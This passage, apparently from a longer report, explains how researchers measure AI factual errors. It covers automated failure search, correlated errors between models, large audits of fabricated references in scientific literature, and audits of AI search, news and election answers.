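People wrote the questions in these tests in advance, so the tests can reveal only the kinds of failure that those questions happen to trigger. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *PROBELLM*, describe a program that chooses each new question in the light of earlier failures. It works as follows:

1. The program puts questions from an existing benchmark to the model under test until it has collected some failures to start from.
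2. It decides whether to explore widely ("macro" search) or stay close to an earlier question ("micro" search), and picks an earlier question to build on.
3. A second model, GPT-5.2 in the main experiments, writes a new question. In macro search, it sees a sample of the questions so far and must choose a different topic. In micro search, it changes a detail, such as a name. It can search the web and run code to establish the right answer.
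4. The model under test answers, and GPT-5.2 compares the answer with the reference. The program records the result and returns to step 2, until it has asked 100 questions for that benchmark.
5. A model describes what went wrong in each failure. The program converts each question and description into a list of numbers, so that similar failures lie close together, and a clustering algorithm picks out the dense groups.
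6. For each group, a model reads some typical failures. It also reads some from the edge of the group, each paired with a similar question that the model under test answered correctly. It then writes a short description of the failure mode.

The choice in step 2 uses a formula from the study of gambling machines, which balances returning to a machine that has paid out against trying a neglected one. Each candidate question gets the score

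E / n + β × √(ln N / n)

where n is the number of new questions the program has already built on that candidate, E is how many of those the model failed, N is the corresponding total for the level above, and β controls how much the program favours neglected candidates. Suppose that N is 20 and β is 0.5. A candidate with six failures in ten attempts scores 0.6 + 0.27 = 0.87. Another with one failure in two attempts scores 0.5 + 0.61 = 1.11, so the program tries that one next, even though its failure rate is lower.

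Huang and colleagues ran the search on 12 models and five benchmarks. The models failed between 31 and 90 percent of the generated questions, depending on the model and the benchmark. These rates show how well the program finds weak spots, not how often the models err in normal use. The search also produced more groups of failures than the fixed benchmarks did:

| Model | Groups from existing benchmarks | Groups from ProbeLLM |
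|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 19 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 | 11 |
| Ministral 14B | 6 | 18 |

When the researchers mixed equal numbers of failures from both sources and grouped them again, few groups contained failures from both. This supports their conclusion that fixed benchmarks miss many weaknesses.

However, some of the new groups may be new topics rather than new ways of failing, because the grouping uses the text of the question as well as the description of the error, and macro search is designed to move to new topics. One group found for GPT-5.2 concerned hyperfine splitting, a specialised subject in spectroscopy. From that label, a user can learn where to be careful but not what the model does wrong.

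The results also depend on which model writes the questions. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the search found six groups when Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote the questions and 11 when Llama 3.3 70B did. If the search found nearly all the groups, the choice of writer should matter much less.

### What an automated search still misses

ProbeLLM uses only questions with a definite right answer that the question writer can establish, so it does not test whether a long summary leaves out a decisive caveat or a report describes weak evidence too confidently. Huang and colleagues say that others could extend the method to open-ended writing with a suitable judge, but that judge would have to recognise the errors. Even for short questions, human reviewers found the reference answer correct about 94 percent of the time, so some recorded failures may be the question writer's mistakes.

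The method also assumes that failures cluster, so a model that fails on one question will often fail on similar ones. In the mathematical argument for micro search, each variation on a failed question has at least some minimum chance of failing too, so enough variations will almost certainly produce another failure. Errors about isolated facts may not cluster. For example, a model that gives the wrong share for one province's clinics may give the right share for the next province.

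The clustering algorithm left between 32 and 51 percent of failures ungrouped in the five models for which Huang and colleagues report the figure. Some of these may be isolated errors, while others may be the first examples of a failure mode that 100 questions per benchmark were too few to reveal. The search could also miss weaknesses that lie far from every starting question.

### Lists drawn up by experts

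Experts can describe failures that such a program cannot trigger. Vinay lists fifteen failure modes, drawn mainly from earlier research, in reasoning, in input and context, and in the surrounding system. Several produce no warning. For example, when a conversation grows too long, its earliest part can drop out of the text the model receives, and the model continues as if the user had never given the instructions in that part. To save money, a company may send some questions to a weaker model, and users may notice the decline before monitoring detects it. A fabricated fact can also pass from one program to the next as ordinary input.

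ProbeLLM in its present form would find none of these, because it sends single questions to a single model. But Vinay's list does not include how common each failure is, and its categories are so broad that one of them, "Hallucinations and factual inaccuracies", could cover most of the groups that ProbeLLM found. An engineer could use the list to decide which parts of a system to test, and a search program to look for specific weaknesses within one part.

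Both approaches also depend on what someone can already recognise. The experts worked from failures that researchers had noticed, and the program worked from answers that a judge could mark wrong, so neither will find a failure mode that looks like good work to both the researchers and the judge.

### Whether different models make the same mistakes

Asking a second model the same question and comparing the answers is an easy way to look for errors without knowing what kind to expect. If the answers conflict, at least one is probably wrong. Agreement makes an answer more likely to be right, but less so if the models tend to make the same mistakes.

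Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, found that different models' wrong answers to multiple-choice questions were systematically correlated, strongly enough to sort the models into families. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) extended the comparison to as many as 349 models in one data set. For each pair, the researchers measured how often the two models gave the same answer when both were wrong. With four options, two models that chose at random among the three wrong ones would agree a third of the time.

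Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3, for example, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both failed, which were about 22 percent of all questions. A user who checked one model's answers against the other's would have caught almost none of these errors. The researchers knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two models.

Models agreed more on wrong answers when they came from the same developer, shared an architecture or were similar in size. Agreement was also higher among more accurate models, possibly because they no longer make simple errors that vary from model to model, and their remaining errors come from shared training data or misleading questions. If so, using one strong model to check another would catch fewer errors than its accuracy suggests.

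Newer models still fail on many of the same questions. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a benchmark of visual perception, found that eight models all failed 461 of its 2,876 questions, or 16 percent, in each of three runs. That count was made before GPT-6 Astra was added to the test. Failing the same question is weaker evidence of shared errors than giving the same wrong answer, since some questions are just hard. But on these 461 questions, switching to another of the eight models would not have given a user the right answer in any of the runs.

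### When agreement is evidence

A made-up example shows how much shared errors matter. Two models are each wrong on 20 percent of questions. If their errors are independent, both are right on 64 percent of questions and both are wrong on 4 percent. If they give the same wrong answer on a tenth of the questions they both get wrong, they agree on a wrong answer for 0.4 percent of all questions. Only about 0.6 percent of the answers they agree on are then wrong.

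Now suppose that when one model is wrong, the other is also wrong 60 percent of the time, and that when both are wrong, they give the same answer 80 percent of the time. They then agree on a wrong answer to 9.6 percent of questions and on the right answer to 72 percent. About 12 percent of the agreed answers are therefore wrong, compared with 20 percent of a single model's answers. A user who assumed that the models' errors were independent would have expected less than 1 percent.

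Fabricated references seem to be closer to the first case, because there are countless ways to invent a paper. In Naser's study, only 16.5 percent of titles named by a single model matched a real paper, compared with 87.4 percent of those named by two models and 95.6 percent of those named by three or more. These figures may overstate how well the method works. If they include the prompts that supplied a list of candidate papers, the models agreed partly because they were all choosing from the same list.

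Naser's figures also concern only whether a paper exists. Three models can name the same real paper and attribute the same false finding to it, and comparing their answers will not reveal the error. Models that search the web can also agree because they read the same source, such as the newspaper article that gives 38 percent for the province's clinics.

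## Audits of references in scientific papers

Tests like Naser's measure how often models fabricate references when asked for them, but not how many of those references are published. Researchers can measure that too, because a program can usually determine whether a cited work exists by searching a few databases. By contrast, to check the claim that 38 percent of a province's clinics lack reliable electricity, someone has to find the right survey and read it. Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) chose to audit references in *Phantom References* because references are easier to check than a paper's technical statements, which often take an expert to judge.

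### How Zhao and colleagues matched 111 million references

The largest audit, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, May 2026), examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four archives. Three hold preprints, which are papers that authors post without waiting for peer review: arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and the humanities). The fourth, PubMed Central (PMC), holds biomedical journal articles, and the audit included a random 10 percent of its papers from 2020 to 2025.

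The matching had five steps:

1. A program extracted each reference and picked out the title. For 61 percent of the arXiv papers it could read the authors' own source files, and for the rest it had to recover the text from PDFs.
2. The program looked for the title in an index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, two large databases of scholarly works. It found 95.1 percent of the references.
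3. GPT-4o mini went through the remaining 4.9 percent and removed items that were probably not academic works. That left 2.33 percent unmatched.
4. The program extracted the remaining titles again with a better method and repeated the search, which left 1.54 percent.
5. The program searched Google Scholar for the rest. A reference passed if Google Scholar had a clearly matching record, or if several papers cited a work with the same title.

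The procedure checks only titles, so a reference with a real title and invented authors passes. The last step accepts real but obscure works that are missing from the databases, but it can also accept a fabricated reference once several papers have copied it.

### Counting the excess

Many unmatched references describe real works that no database lists, or have titles that the program garbled. The share of unmatched references was fairly stable until late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and rose sharply afterwards. Zhao and colleagues treat the earlier share as their method's ordinary error rate and attribute only the increase to language models.

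In an invented example, an archive's papers from 2022 contain 100,000 references, of which 1,500, or 1.5 percent, remain unmatched. Its papers from 2025 contain 200,000 references, of which 3,800, or 1.9 percent, remain unmatched. At the 2022 rate, 3,000 would be unmatched, so an estimated 800 references, or 0.4 percent of the 2025 total, are fabricated.

The method does not identify which of the 3,800 unmatched references are the 800 fabricated ones, and a reference picked from them at random would have only a 21 percent chance of being fabricated. The subtraction cancels any error that stays constant, such as a tendency to misread one journal's format, but not one that grows. If ordinary failures had risen to 1.7 percent by 2025, perhaps because authors were citing more work that was too new for the databases, they would account for 3,400 of the unmatched references, and the true excess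 would be 400, half the estimate.

Zhao and colleagues estimated the excess with a regression and report that it held up under several alternative calculations. Their data end in August 2025, when the estimates were as follows:

| Archive | References examined, whole period | Share fabricated, August 2025 | Fabricated references that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
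| bioRxiv | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
| PMC | 19.2 million | 0.27% | 8,140 |

If the trends continued to December, the four archives gained roughly 150,000 fabricated references in 2025, provided the baseline is right. The exact estimate is 146,932, but the data don't support that much precision. Almost two-thirds of the August total comes from PMC, and the researchers appear to have scaled the PMC figure up from their 10 percent sample, which averaged fewer than 300,000 references a month. The figures for the last four months of the year are projections.

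These rates are far below those in laboratory tests. Zhao and colleagues cite experiments in which 19.9 to 91.4 percent of model-written references were fabricated. Most references in published papers still come from people or databases, and authors presumably delete some of the fabricated references that models write.

### A few in each of many papers

Zhao and colleagues found that fabricated references were mostly spread thinly across many papers, rather than concentrated in a few that a model wrote almost entirely. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to a tenth of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by 0.1 points. In PMC, the increases were 1.4 and 0.02 points. SSRN is a partial exception, with increases of 7.4 and 2.0 points, so papers with very bad reference lists also seem to have become more common there.

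The fabricated references are spread thinly across papers, which is consistent with authors asking a model for suggestions, receiving a mixture of real and fabricated works, and keeping some without looking them up. The thin spread also makes the errors hard to notice, because a reviewer who checks five of a paper's 40 references will usually pick five real ones.

Fabricated references are more common where the writing shows signs of AI assistance. The researchers estimated language model use in each subfield from the wording of arXiv abstracts and compared it with the subfield's rate of fabricated references. The correlation was 0.44, which leaves about four-fifths of the variation between subfields unexplained. Individual papers with stronger signs of AI-assisted writing also had higher rates. The correlation does not show that the tool used for the prose also produced the fabricated references,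 because hurried authors may be more likely both to use a model for their prose and to skip checking their references.

The steepest rise began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Zhao and colleagues suggest that authors began to get references from models in large numbers only when AI search tools and research assistants became available. The delay between submitting a paper and publishing it could also explain the timing, but it is a better explanation for journals than for arXiv, where papers can appear without waiting for a journal.

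Less experienced researchers were more likely to cite works that do not exist. By the end of 2022, the last authors of arXiv papers with fabricated references had published 62 percent fewer papers than the last authors of comparable papers. In PMC the difference was 27 percent. By 2025 these authors were publishing about as much as the comparison group. When a fabricated reference named a real researcher, that person tended to be prominent, with 69 percent more publications than the authors in comparable real references. A reviewer may therefore recognise the name and find the reference more credible.

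### What moderators and journals let through

arXiv's moderators screen submissions with the help of automated tools, but they do not check reference lists systematically. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 manuscripts that the moderators had rejected. By August 2025 about 2.2 percent of the references in rejected manuscripts were fabricated, several times the rate in accepted papers, presumably because such references tend to accompany other faults. But accepted papers far outnumber rejected ones, and the researchers estimate that 78.8 percent of fabricated references passed moderation.

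They also traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to the versions that journals later published. An estimated 85.3 percent of the fabricated references remained. That figure may be too high, because some unmatched references describe real works that the databases lack. Editors have no reason to remove those, so any miscounted as fabricated would raise the estimate. The sample also leaves out preprints that journals rejected, including any rejected because of their references.

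Journals may therefore stop more fabricated references than the 85.3 percent suggests. Joe Shockman runs Grounded AI, which sells reference-checking software to publishers. In *The Growing Problem of Hallucinated Citations*, a *Nature* feature by Naddaf and Quill (2026), he says that the software flags about ten times as many problematic citations in submissions as in published papers. Both findings can be true if journals reject many of the worst manuscripts but seldom correct the reference lists of those they accept.

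A journal's reputation offers only limited protection against these errors. Zhao and colleagues found that error rates in PMC were markedly higher in the tenth of journals with the lowest impact and markedly lower in the tenth with the highest, but showed no steady trend in between.

Once a fabricated reference is in print, it can get its own catalogue entry. Google Scholar lists some works only because other papers cite them. Among these entries, the researchers found a growing number that they could not link to any real publication, with a steep increase since 2024 in all four archives. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) gives the example of a Google Scholar entry for "Distraction-based attack prompts", a supposed 2024 conference paper that does not exist but is cited by at least two real papers. An author who looks up the title to check that it is real will find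 the entry, so the error can recirculate through the catalogue. Fabricated references can also escape an audit that accepts a title because several papers cite it.

### The smaller count in *The Lancet*

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published another large audit in *The Lancet* in May 2026, with a much lower total. They examined 2,471,758 papers in PMC's open-access collection, dated from January 2023 to February 18, 2026, and found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, according to Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026).

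Their program fetched the record for each reference's identifier, such as a DOI, and compared it with the reference. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), from an infectious-disease research centre at the University of Minnesota, describes what happened next. If the two disagreed and a series of filters had ruled out innocent explanations, the program searched for the cited work in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. It counted a work that appeared in none of them as fabricated, and a real work with the wrong identifier as an ordinary reference error.

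In 2023, one paper in 2,828 contained at least one fabricated reference. The rate rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 among papers from January and early February 2026, about ten times the 2023 rate. The twelvefold rise reported in headlines is in the number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers, which went from about 4 in 2023 to 51.3 at the end of 2025. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that 91 percent of the affected papers had only one or two fabricated references, and that publishers had acted on fewer than 2 percent of the affected papers by February. Zhao and colleagues also found that fabricated references were spread thinly across papers.

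In one of the worst cases, a 2025 paper on a surgical technique, 18 of 30 references were fabricated. The rate of fabrication was 57 percent higher in review articles than in other papers. This is a particular concern because doctors and the writers of clinical guidelines use reviews in place of the original studies.

### Why the two totals differ

Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, set the two audits side by side. The main differences are these:

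| | Zhao and colleagues | Topaz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and a sample of PMC | PMC's open-access collection |
| Period | January 2020 to August 2025 | January 2023 to February 2026 |
| References covered | All that appear to be academic works | The 97.1 million of 125.6 million with an identifier |
| Counted as fabricated | The rise in unmatched titles since 2022 | Individual works that the program flagged and could not find |
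| Result | 146,932 in 2025 | 4,046 in about three years |

The choice of archives explains only a small part of the gap, because the rates also differ within PMC. The *Lancet* audit checked about 39 references per paper, so its rate of 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers is about 0.013 percent of the references checked. Zhao and colleagues estimated a rate of 0.27 percent for PMC in August 2025, about 20 times as high.

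Topaz and colleagues left 28.5 million references without identifiers out of the *Lancet* audit, which probably matters a great deal. A work that does not exist has no identifier of its own, so a reference to it enters the audit only if a model, an author or a publisher's software has attached one that belongs to something else. Fabricated references are therefore likely to be more common among the excluded references than among the rest. A reader made the same point in a comment on Retraction Watch's article.

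The audits also treat doubtful cases differently. Topaz and colleagues counted a reference only after it had failed every test, and they estimate that 91 percent of those they counted were fabricated. By that estimate, they counted about 360 of the 4,046 by mistake. They did not estimate how many fabricated references their program missed. Zhao and colleagues do not judge individual references, so they can include cases that nobody could confirm one by one, but their total depends on the assumption that ordinary failures stayed level.

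*Nature*'s reporters provide a rough check on both. Working with the company Grounded AI, Naddaf and Quill randomly sampled more than 4,000 publications from 2025 by five large publishers. The company's software ranked them by how suspicious they looked, and the reporters checked the top 100 by hand. They confirmed that 65 contained at least one reference to a work that did not seem to exist. Another 22 contained only real references, and 13 were unclear. Even if no other publication in the sample had a fabricated reference, the rate would be about 1.6 percent, roughly seven times the *Lancet* rate of one in 458 for the same year. That is close to the 1.4-point increase in the proportion of PMC papers with a small share of unmatched references.

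The samples cover different fields and publishers, so the match with PMC may be partly coincidence. Still, the hand-checked result makes it likely that the *Lancet* audit missed most affected papers, so its total is best read as a minimum. Naddaf and Quill apply their rate to the roughly seven million scholarly publications of 2025 and estimate that more than 110,000 contain invalid references. Their sample excluded smaller publishers, which may have a different rate.

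### Conference papers checked by hand

Audits of single conferences are small enough for people to check every suspicious reference. Sakai and colleagues examined all 17,842 papers published at three language-processing conferences (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP) in 2024 and 2025. Their software flagged 2,950 papers. The researchers checked these by hand and found fabricated references in only 295, so nine out of ten were false alarms. The number of affected papers rose from 20 in 2024 (0.3 percent) to 275 in 2025 (2.6 percent). The share was 3.7 percent at EMNLP, the last of the 2025 conferences. The true figures may be higher, since the researchers checked only references that mentioned arXiv or one of the field's own conferences.

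In *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*, Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026) compared the 2021 and 2025 proceedings of four conferences on high-performance computing. They looked for references whose titles did not exist at the cited location, and found none in 2021 and 38 in 2025, in 13 of 353 papers. Some of the 38 pointed to real works under a reworded title, but the researchers could find no publication similar to the others. In *Testing Our Foundations*, published in September, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2026) searched 113,588 references in papers on computing education since 2021. They confirmed 30 fabricated references in 14 papers, all from 2025 or 2026. At the SIGCSE Technical Symposium, the largest conference in their table, the number rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

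The absence of confirmed cases from earlier years suggests that people rarely invented references by accident before they had language models, and that most of the unmatched references in the older papers Zhao and colleagues examined are matching failures.

The work by Denny and colleagues also suggests that title searches miss many fabrications. Only 13 of their 30 references were entirely invented. The other 17 combined a real title with false details, always including at least one false author, so a title search would have passed them. Such hybrids were the majority in this small sample, although Zhao and colleagues regard them as relatively unimportant.

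Audits of the same set of papers can produce different results if they define fabrication differently. The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* reports that GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection software, scanned 4,841 papers accepted by the AI conference NeurIPS in 2025. It confirmed at least 100 fabricated references in 51 papers, about 1 percent of those scanned. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 100 such references from the conference into types and counts 53 affected papers. Russinovich and colleagues audited the same conference with their own software and found at least two likely fabrications in about 5 percent of the papers. They counted likely cases, whereas GPTZero counted confirmed ones, and they included real works whose listed authors are substantially wrong.

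Future audits of proceedings may find fewer errors because organisers have begun to remove them. The programme chairs of ACL (2026) ran an automated check on the final versions of accepted papers and had people review every flagged citation. They found more than 100 papers that had passed peer review but cited non-existent works. They rejected these papers before publication, so a later audit of only the published proceedings will not include them.

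### When the audit makes the errors

In January 2026, İlter reported that 17 percent of the citations in 50 surveys of research on language models led to no existing work. After a reader's question prompted a second look, İlter withdrew that result in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) and published a corrected audit of the same papers in November.

None of the 939 citations that the original program flagged was fabricated. The program read the references from PDFs, where spaces often disappear, so it looked up identifiers with the next word attached, failed to find them, and recorded them as invented. It also mistook fragments of tables for references and extracted no citations from 16 of the 50 papers.

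For the new audit, İlter took the references from the authors' source files and judged the doubtful ones individually, with help from Claude. İlter found 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14 percent. The first audit had wrongly flagged hundreds of real references as fabricated and missed all 13 of these, nine of which were in papers from which its program had extracted nothing.

An error of this kind would distort the estimate by Zhao and colleagues less, because lost spaces affect papers from 2021 as much as those from 2025 and the subtraction removes their effect. İlter's first audit had no earlier papers to compare with. Its corrected rate is well below the 0.39 percent that the excess method gives for arXiv, even though authors who write about language models might be expected to use them heavily. The sample is too small to show whether the rates really differ. Eleven of the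 13 fabricated references came from two papers, and one more paper with seven, like the worst of them, would have raised the rate by about half.

Some of these references would mislead even a careful reader. Nine combined parts of real works, and two of those included the correct arXiv identifier of the paper they distorted. Someone who clicked the link would reach a real paper on the right subject and might not notice that its title and authors differed from those in the reference.

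### Who wrote the fabricated references

No audit can prove that a model wrote a particular reference. The evidence that models produced the false references is their timing, the near-absence of earlier examples and the link with AI-assisted writing. İlter adds that the same invented co-authors appeared in different entries, which is hard to explain as separate human mistakes. In one conference paper, Bienz and colleagues found a genuine reference whose web link ended in a tag that pointed to ChatGPT, although the paper's authors had acknowledged using AI only for grammar.

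Some fabricated references may come from paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent or low-quality manuscripts. Topaz and colleagues found signs of such mills. CIDRAP reports that in one surgical journal, 11 papers from 2025 with the same two core authors contained a total of 15 fabricated references. Paper mills can use language models too, but a fabricated reference in a fraudulent paper is not necessarily an unintended error. Authors can also copy a false entry from Google Scholar without using a model themselves, so Sakai and colleagues argue that a fabricated reference does not prove AI use. A model may still have written the original, several papers earlier. The audits count both originals and copies, so their totals do not show how many separate errors models made.

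Zhao and colleagues argue that reference errors are probably less common in science than in government reports, court filings and journalism, because science has databases, strong citation habits and several layers of review. Weak checking does let more errors through, but their data come only from research papers, and a model has fewer chances to fabricate a reference in a document that contains few of them.

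### Real works that do not support the claim

All of these audits test only whether a cited work exists, not whether it supports the sentence that cites it. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research ethics at Northwestern University, told Retraction Watch that fabricated references are "low-hanging fruit" and that inaccurate, biased or incomplete citations are the bigger problem. Zhao and colleagues think miscitation is more common than fabrication, and note that nobody can yet reliably detect it on a large scale.

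The excess method would be harder to apply to miscitation, even with a good detector. People almost never cited non-existent works before 2023, so a few hundred cases stand out, but they have always cited real works carelessly. Topaz and colleagues mention reviews that found some kind of error in about a quarter of the references in medical articles. With a baseline that high, a small change in how strictly the detector judged citations could look like a rise in miscitation or hide a real one.

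## Audits of search answers, news, Wikipedia and clinical notes

Researchers audit references by looking up each cited work in a database. No such database covers facts like a museum's opening year or a ballot deadline, so auditors of other text need a different standard. Some write down the right answers first and mark a system against them. Others check only whether the pages a system cites support what it wrote. Checking citations takes no knowledge of the subject, but it passes a false statement if the cited page contains the same error and fails a true one if the system cites the wrong page.

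### Google's AI Overviews

AI Overviews are the summaries that Google's Gemini models write above the ordinary search results. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, checked the citations in these summaries. They ran 55,393 trending searches from the United States between March 13 and April 21, 2026, and collected 7,583 overviews. Another company's model, Grok 4.1 Fast, split the overviews into 98,020 single claims and compared each claim with the full text of the cited pages. The pages did not support 11.0 percent of the claims:

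- For 7.0 percent, no cited page mentioned the claim.
- For 2.7 percent, a cited page contradicted it. One overview described Artemis II as orbiting the Moon, while its source described a loop around the Moon without entering orbit.
- For 1.4 percent, the cited pages contradicted each other.

Two people reviewed 100 of the model's verdicts and overruled two, both for being too lenient. The step that split overviews into claims missed about 17 percent of the facts in a sample of 100 overviews, so those facts went unchecked.

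The 11 percent may also be too high. The program did not read YouTube, Facebook or other social platforms, and more than half of the unsupported claims came from overviews that cited at least one such page. If those pages supported every one of these claims, the rate would fall to about 5.3 percent. Cited pages about weather forecasts and school closures had often changed by the time the program fetched them, and an accurate forecast then counted as an error.

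Oumi, a company that sells tools for building AI models, tested Google's AI Overviews for the *New York Times*. It took its questions and answers from SimpleQA, an OpenAI benchmark of short factual questions. GPT-5 judged whether each overview answered the question correctly, and Oumi's own model judged whether the citations supported every sentence. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports the results for 4,326 searches. The share of correct overviews rose from 85 percent in October 2025, when Gemini 2 wrote them, to 91 percent in February 2026, when Gemini 3 did. Over the same period, the share of correct answers that the citations did not fully support rose from 37 to 56 percent.

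By Oumi's count, only 39 percent of the February overviews were both correct and fully supported. Its rate of unsupported claims was also three times the rate that Xu and colleagues found for the same product a few weeks later:

| | Oumi | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Searches | SimpleQA questions | Trending searches, half of them about sport |
| What the judge compared with each claim | The passage that the citation link pointed to | The full text of the cited pages |
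| Judge | Oumi's HallOumi++ | Grok 4.1 Fast |
| Claims without support | 33% | 11% |

The choice of text probably explains much of the gap. An overview can draw on a paragraph that its link does not highlight, and Oumi acknowledges that it could not see exactly which text Gemini had used. Oumi also checked its support judge by hand on a sample it describes as 25 accurate overviews.

The questions also differ. The Decoder points out that SimpleQA includes only questions that at least one model had failed. Google's spokesperson, Ned Adriance, said that the study had "serious holes" because the benchmark contains wrong answers and does not resemble what people search for. Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores on a version Google has corrected are within about three points of their scores on SimpleQA. This addresses the wrong answers but not the complaint that the questions do not resemble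 real searches.

Some errors in Oumi's test came from misreading a good source. Google found the Classical Music Hall of Fame's web page, which lists Yo-Yo Ma as a member, but answered that there was no record of his induction. A user who sees that the citation leads to the right website has little reason to doubt the answer.

People also confuse the two measures when they quote them. *AI and Elections* (2026), by the American elections group States United, calls the 37 and 56 percent "error rates", although all the answers behind those figures were correct.

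### News answers

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants* in October 2025. Journalists from 22 broadcasters judged about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of the answers and sourcing problems in 31 percent. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) was still citing both figures the following July. Major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information, affected about 20 percent of the answers. The 45 percent figure is a poor estimate of how often the assistants got the news wrong, because it could include answers that only credited a true statement to the wrong outlet.

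The definition of an error made an even larger difference in a May 2026 test by the start-up Forum AI, which put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. According to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), nearly 36 percent of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, but 90 percent failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Bias is harder to judge than a date, and The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI graded the answers with its own AI model, built with advice from experts. Anthropic asked to see the underlying data, and the other three companies did not comment.

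The error rate depends on the task as much as on the definition of an error. In March 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools answered more than 60 percent of the queries incorrectly, with rates from 37 percent for Perplexity to 94 percent for Grok 3, according to Fortune (2025). Few people use a chatbot to identify an article from an excerpt, and the test is more like the reference tests that Naser and others ran than like a question about yesterday's news.

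Most of these auditors asked each question once. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, and its fact checkers marked the answers. Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the central falsehoods on sensitive subjects such as asylum support. But some models presented outdated policies as current, and several stated a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied in all four nations. By repeating the questions, Full Fact also found that some models changed their answers from one day to the next. The benchmark has only 22 questions, so its results are weak evidence of how often chatbots err on other subjects.

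### Election answers

Answers about election rules are easier to audit than most news because a government office publishes the correct rules. The rules are also hard for models to get right, because they differ between states and change between elections. In an early test in 2024, more than 40 election officials and other experts put 26 questions to five models, and a majority of the testers rated about half of the answers inaccurate. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reports that no model correctly stated that Texas voters may not wear campaign clothing, such as a MAGA hat, at the polls.

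More recent results depend heavily on the difficulty of the questions. States United asked simple ones, such as when a state holds its primary and how to register to vote. It found factual errors in 6.9 percent of Google's AI answers and 8.2 percent of ChatGPT's in September and October 2025, and none in 402 responses in January and February 2026.

That improvement is partly an artefact. The second round covered different questions and fewer states, and midway through it Google began answering many election queries with only a list of links, which contains no statements that could be wrong. Many of the written answers were also incomplete. When asked who was running for governor, ChatGPT left out declared candidates 88.9 percent of the time.

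De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) used harder questions in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation. In June 2026 they asked six models 15 ordinary voter questions about each of ten states, in both English and Spanish. They compiled full answers from official sources. A language model then flagged possible faults in the models' responses, and seven analysts made the final judgement.

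Of the English answers, 71 percent were accurate and complete, 16 percent were incomplete or unclear, and 12 percent were outdated or wrong. GPT-5.5 did best, with 89 percent accurate and complete, and Muse Spark did worst, with 61 percent. In Spanish, the overall share of accurate and complete answers fell to 55 percent, mostly because more answers left out a deadline, an exception or an accepted document. An audit that counted only false statements would have missed most of that drop.

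Many of the errors involved rules that had recently changed. Five of the six models answered that Arizona voters had five business days after the election to fix a signature that officials could not verify. For 2026 the law allows five calendar days, so a voter who relied on that answer could have missed the deadline by two days. In Pennsylvania, all six models answered in at least one of the two languages that officials could reject a mail ballot just because the date on its envelope was missing or incorrect, although a court had ruled otherwise in 2025. A voter who compared several chatbots might have found that they all gave the old rule.

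The same model could also get a rule right or wrong depending on how the question was asked. Utah asks mail voters to write a four-digit identification number on the ballot, but officials can use the signature instead if the number is missing. When the researchers asked about this directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature option. Of 36 answers to broader questions about voting by mail, nine mentioned the number, and only four of those explained the signature option. A test with only direct questions would therefore overstate how well the models handle the rule.

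De la Fuente and colleagues chose states with recent legal changes, lawsuits or disputes, so their 12 percent figure should be higher than a national average. They also asked each question only once and reached five of the models through developer interfaces, which may lack the election safeguards in the consumer apps.

Meta has no comparable interface for the sixth model, Muse Spark, so the researchers typed the questions into the consumer chatbot by hand. Muse Spark's last-place result is therefore not directly comparable with the other models' results. The researchers collected all the answers in mid-June, more than four months before the November 3 election, and developers may have later changed how their chatbots handle voting questions. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, had partnerships with Democracy Works, a nonpartisan provider of voter information, and the June answers may not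 fully reflect any resulting improvements.

### Wikipedia

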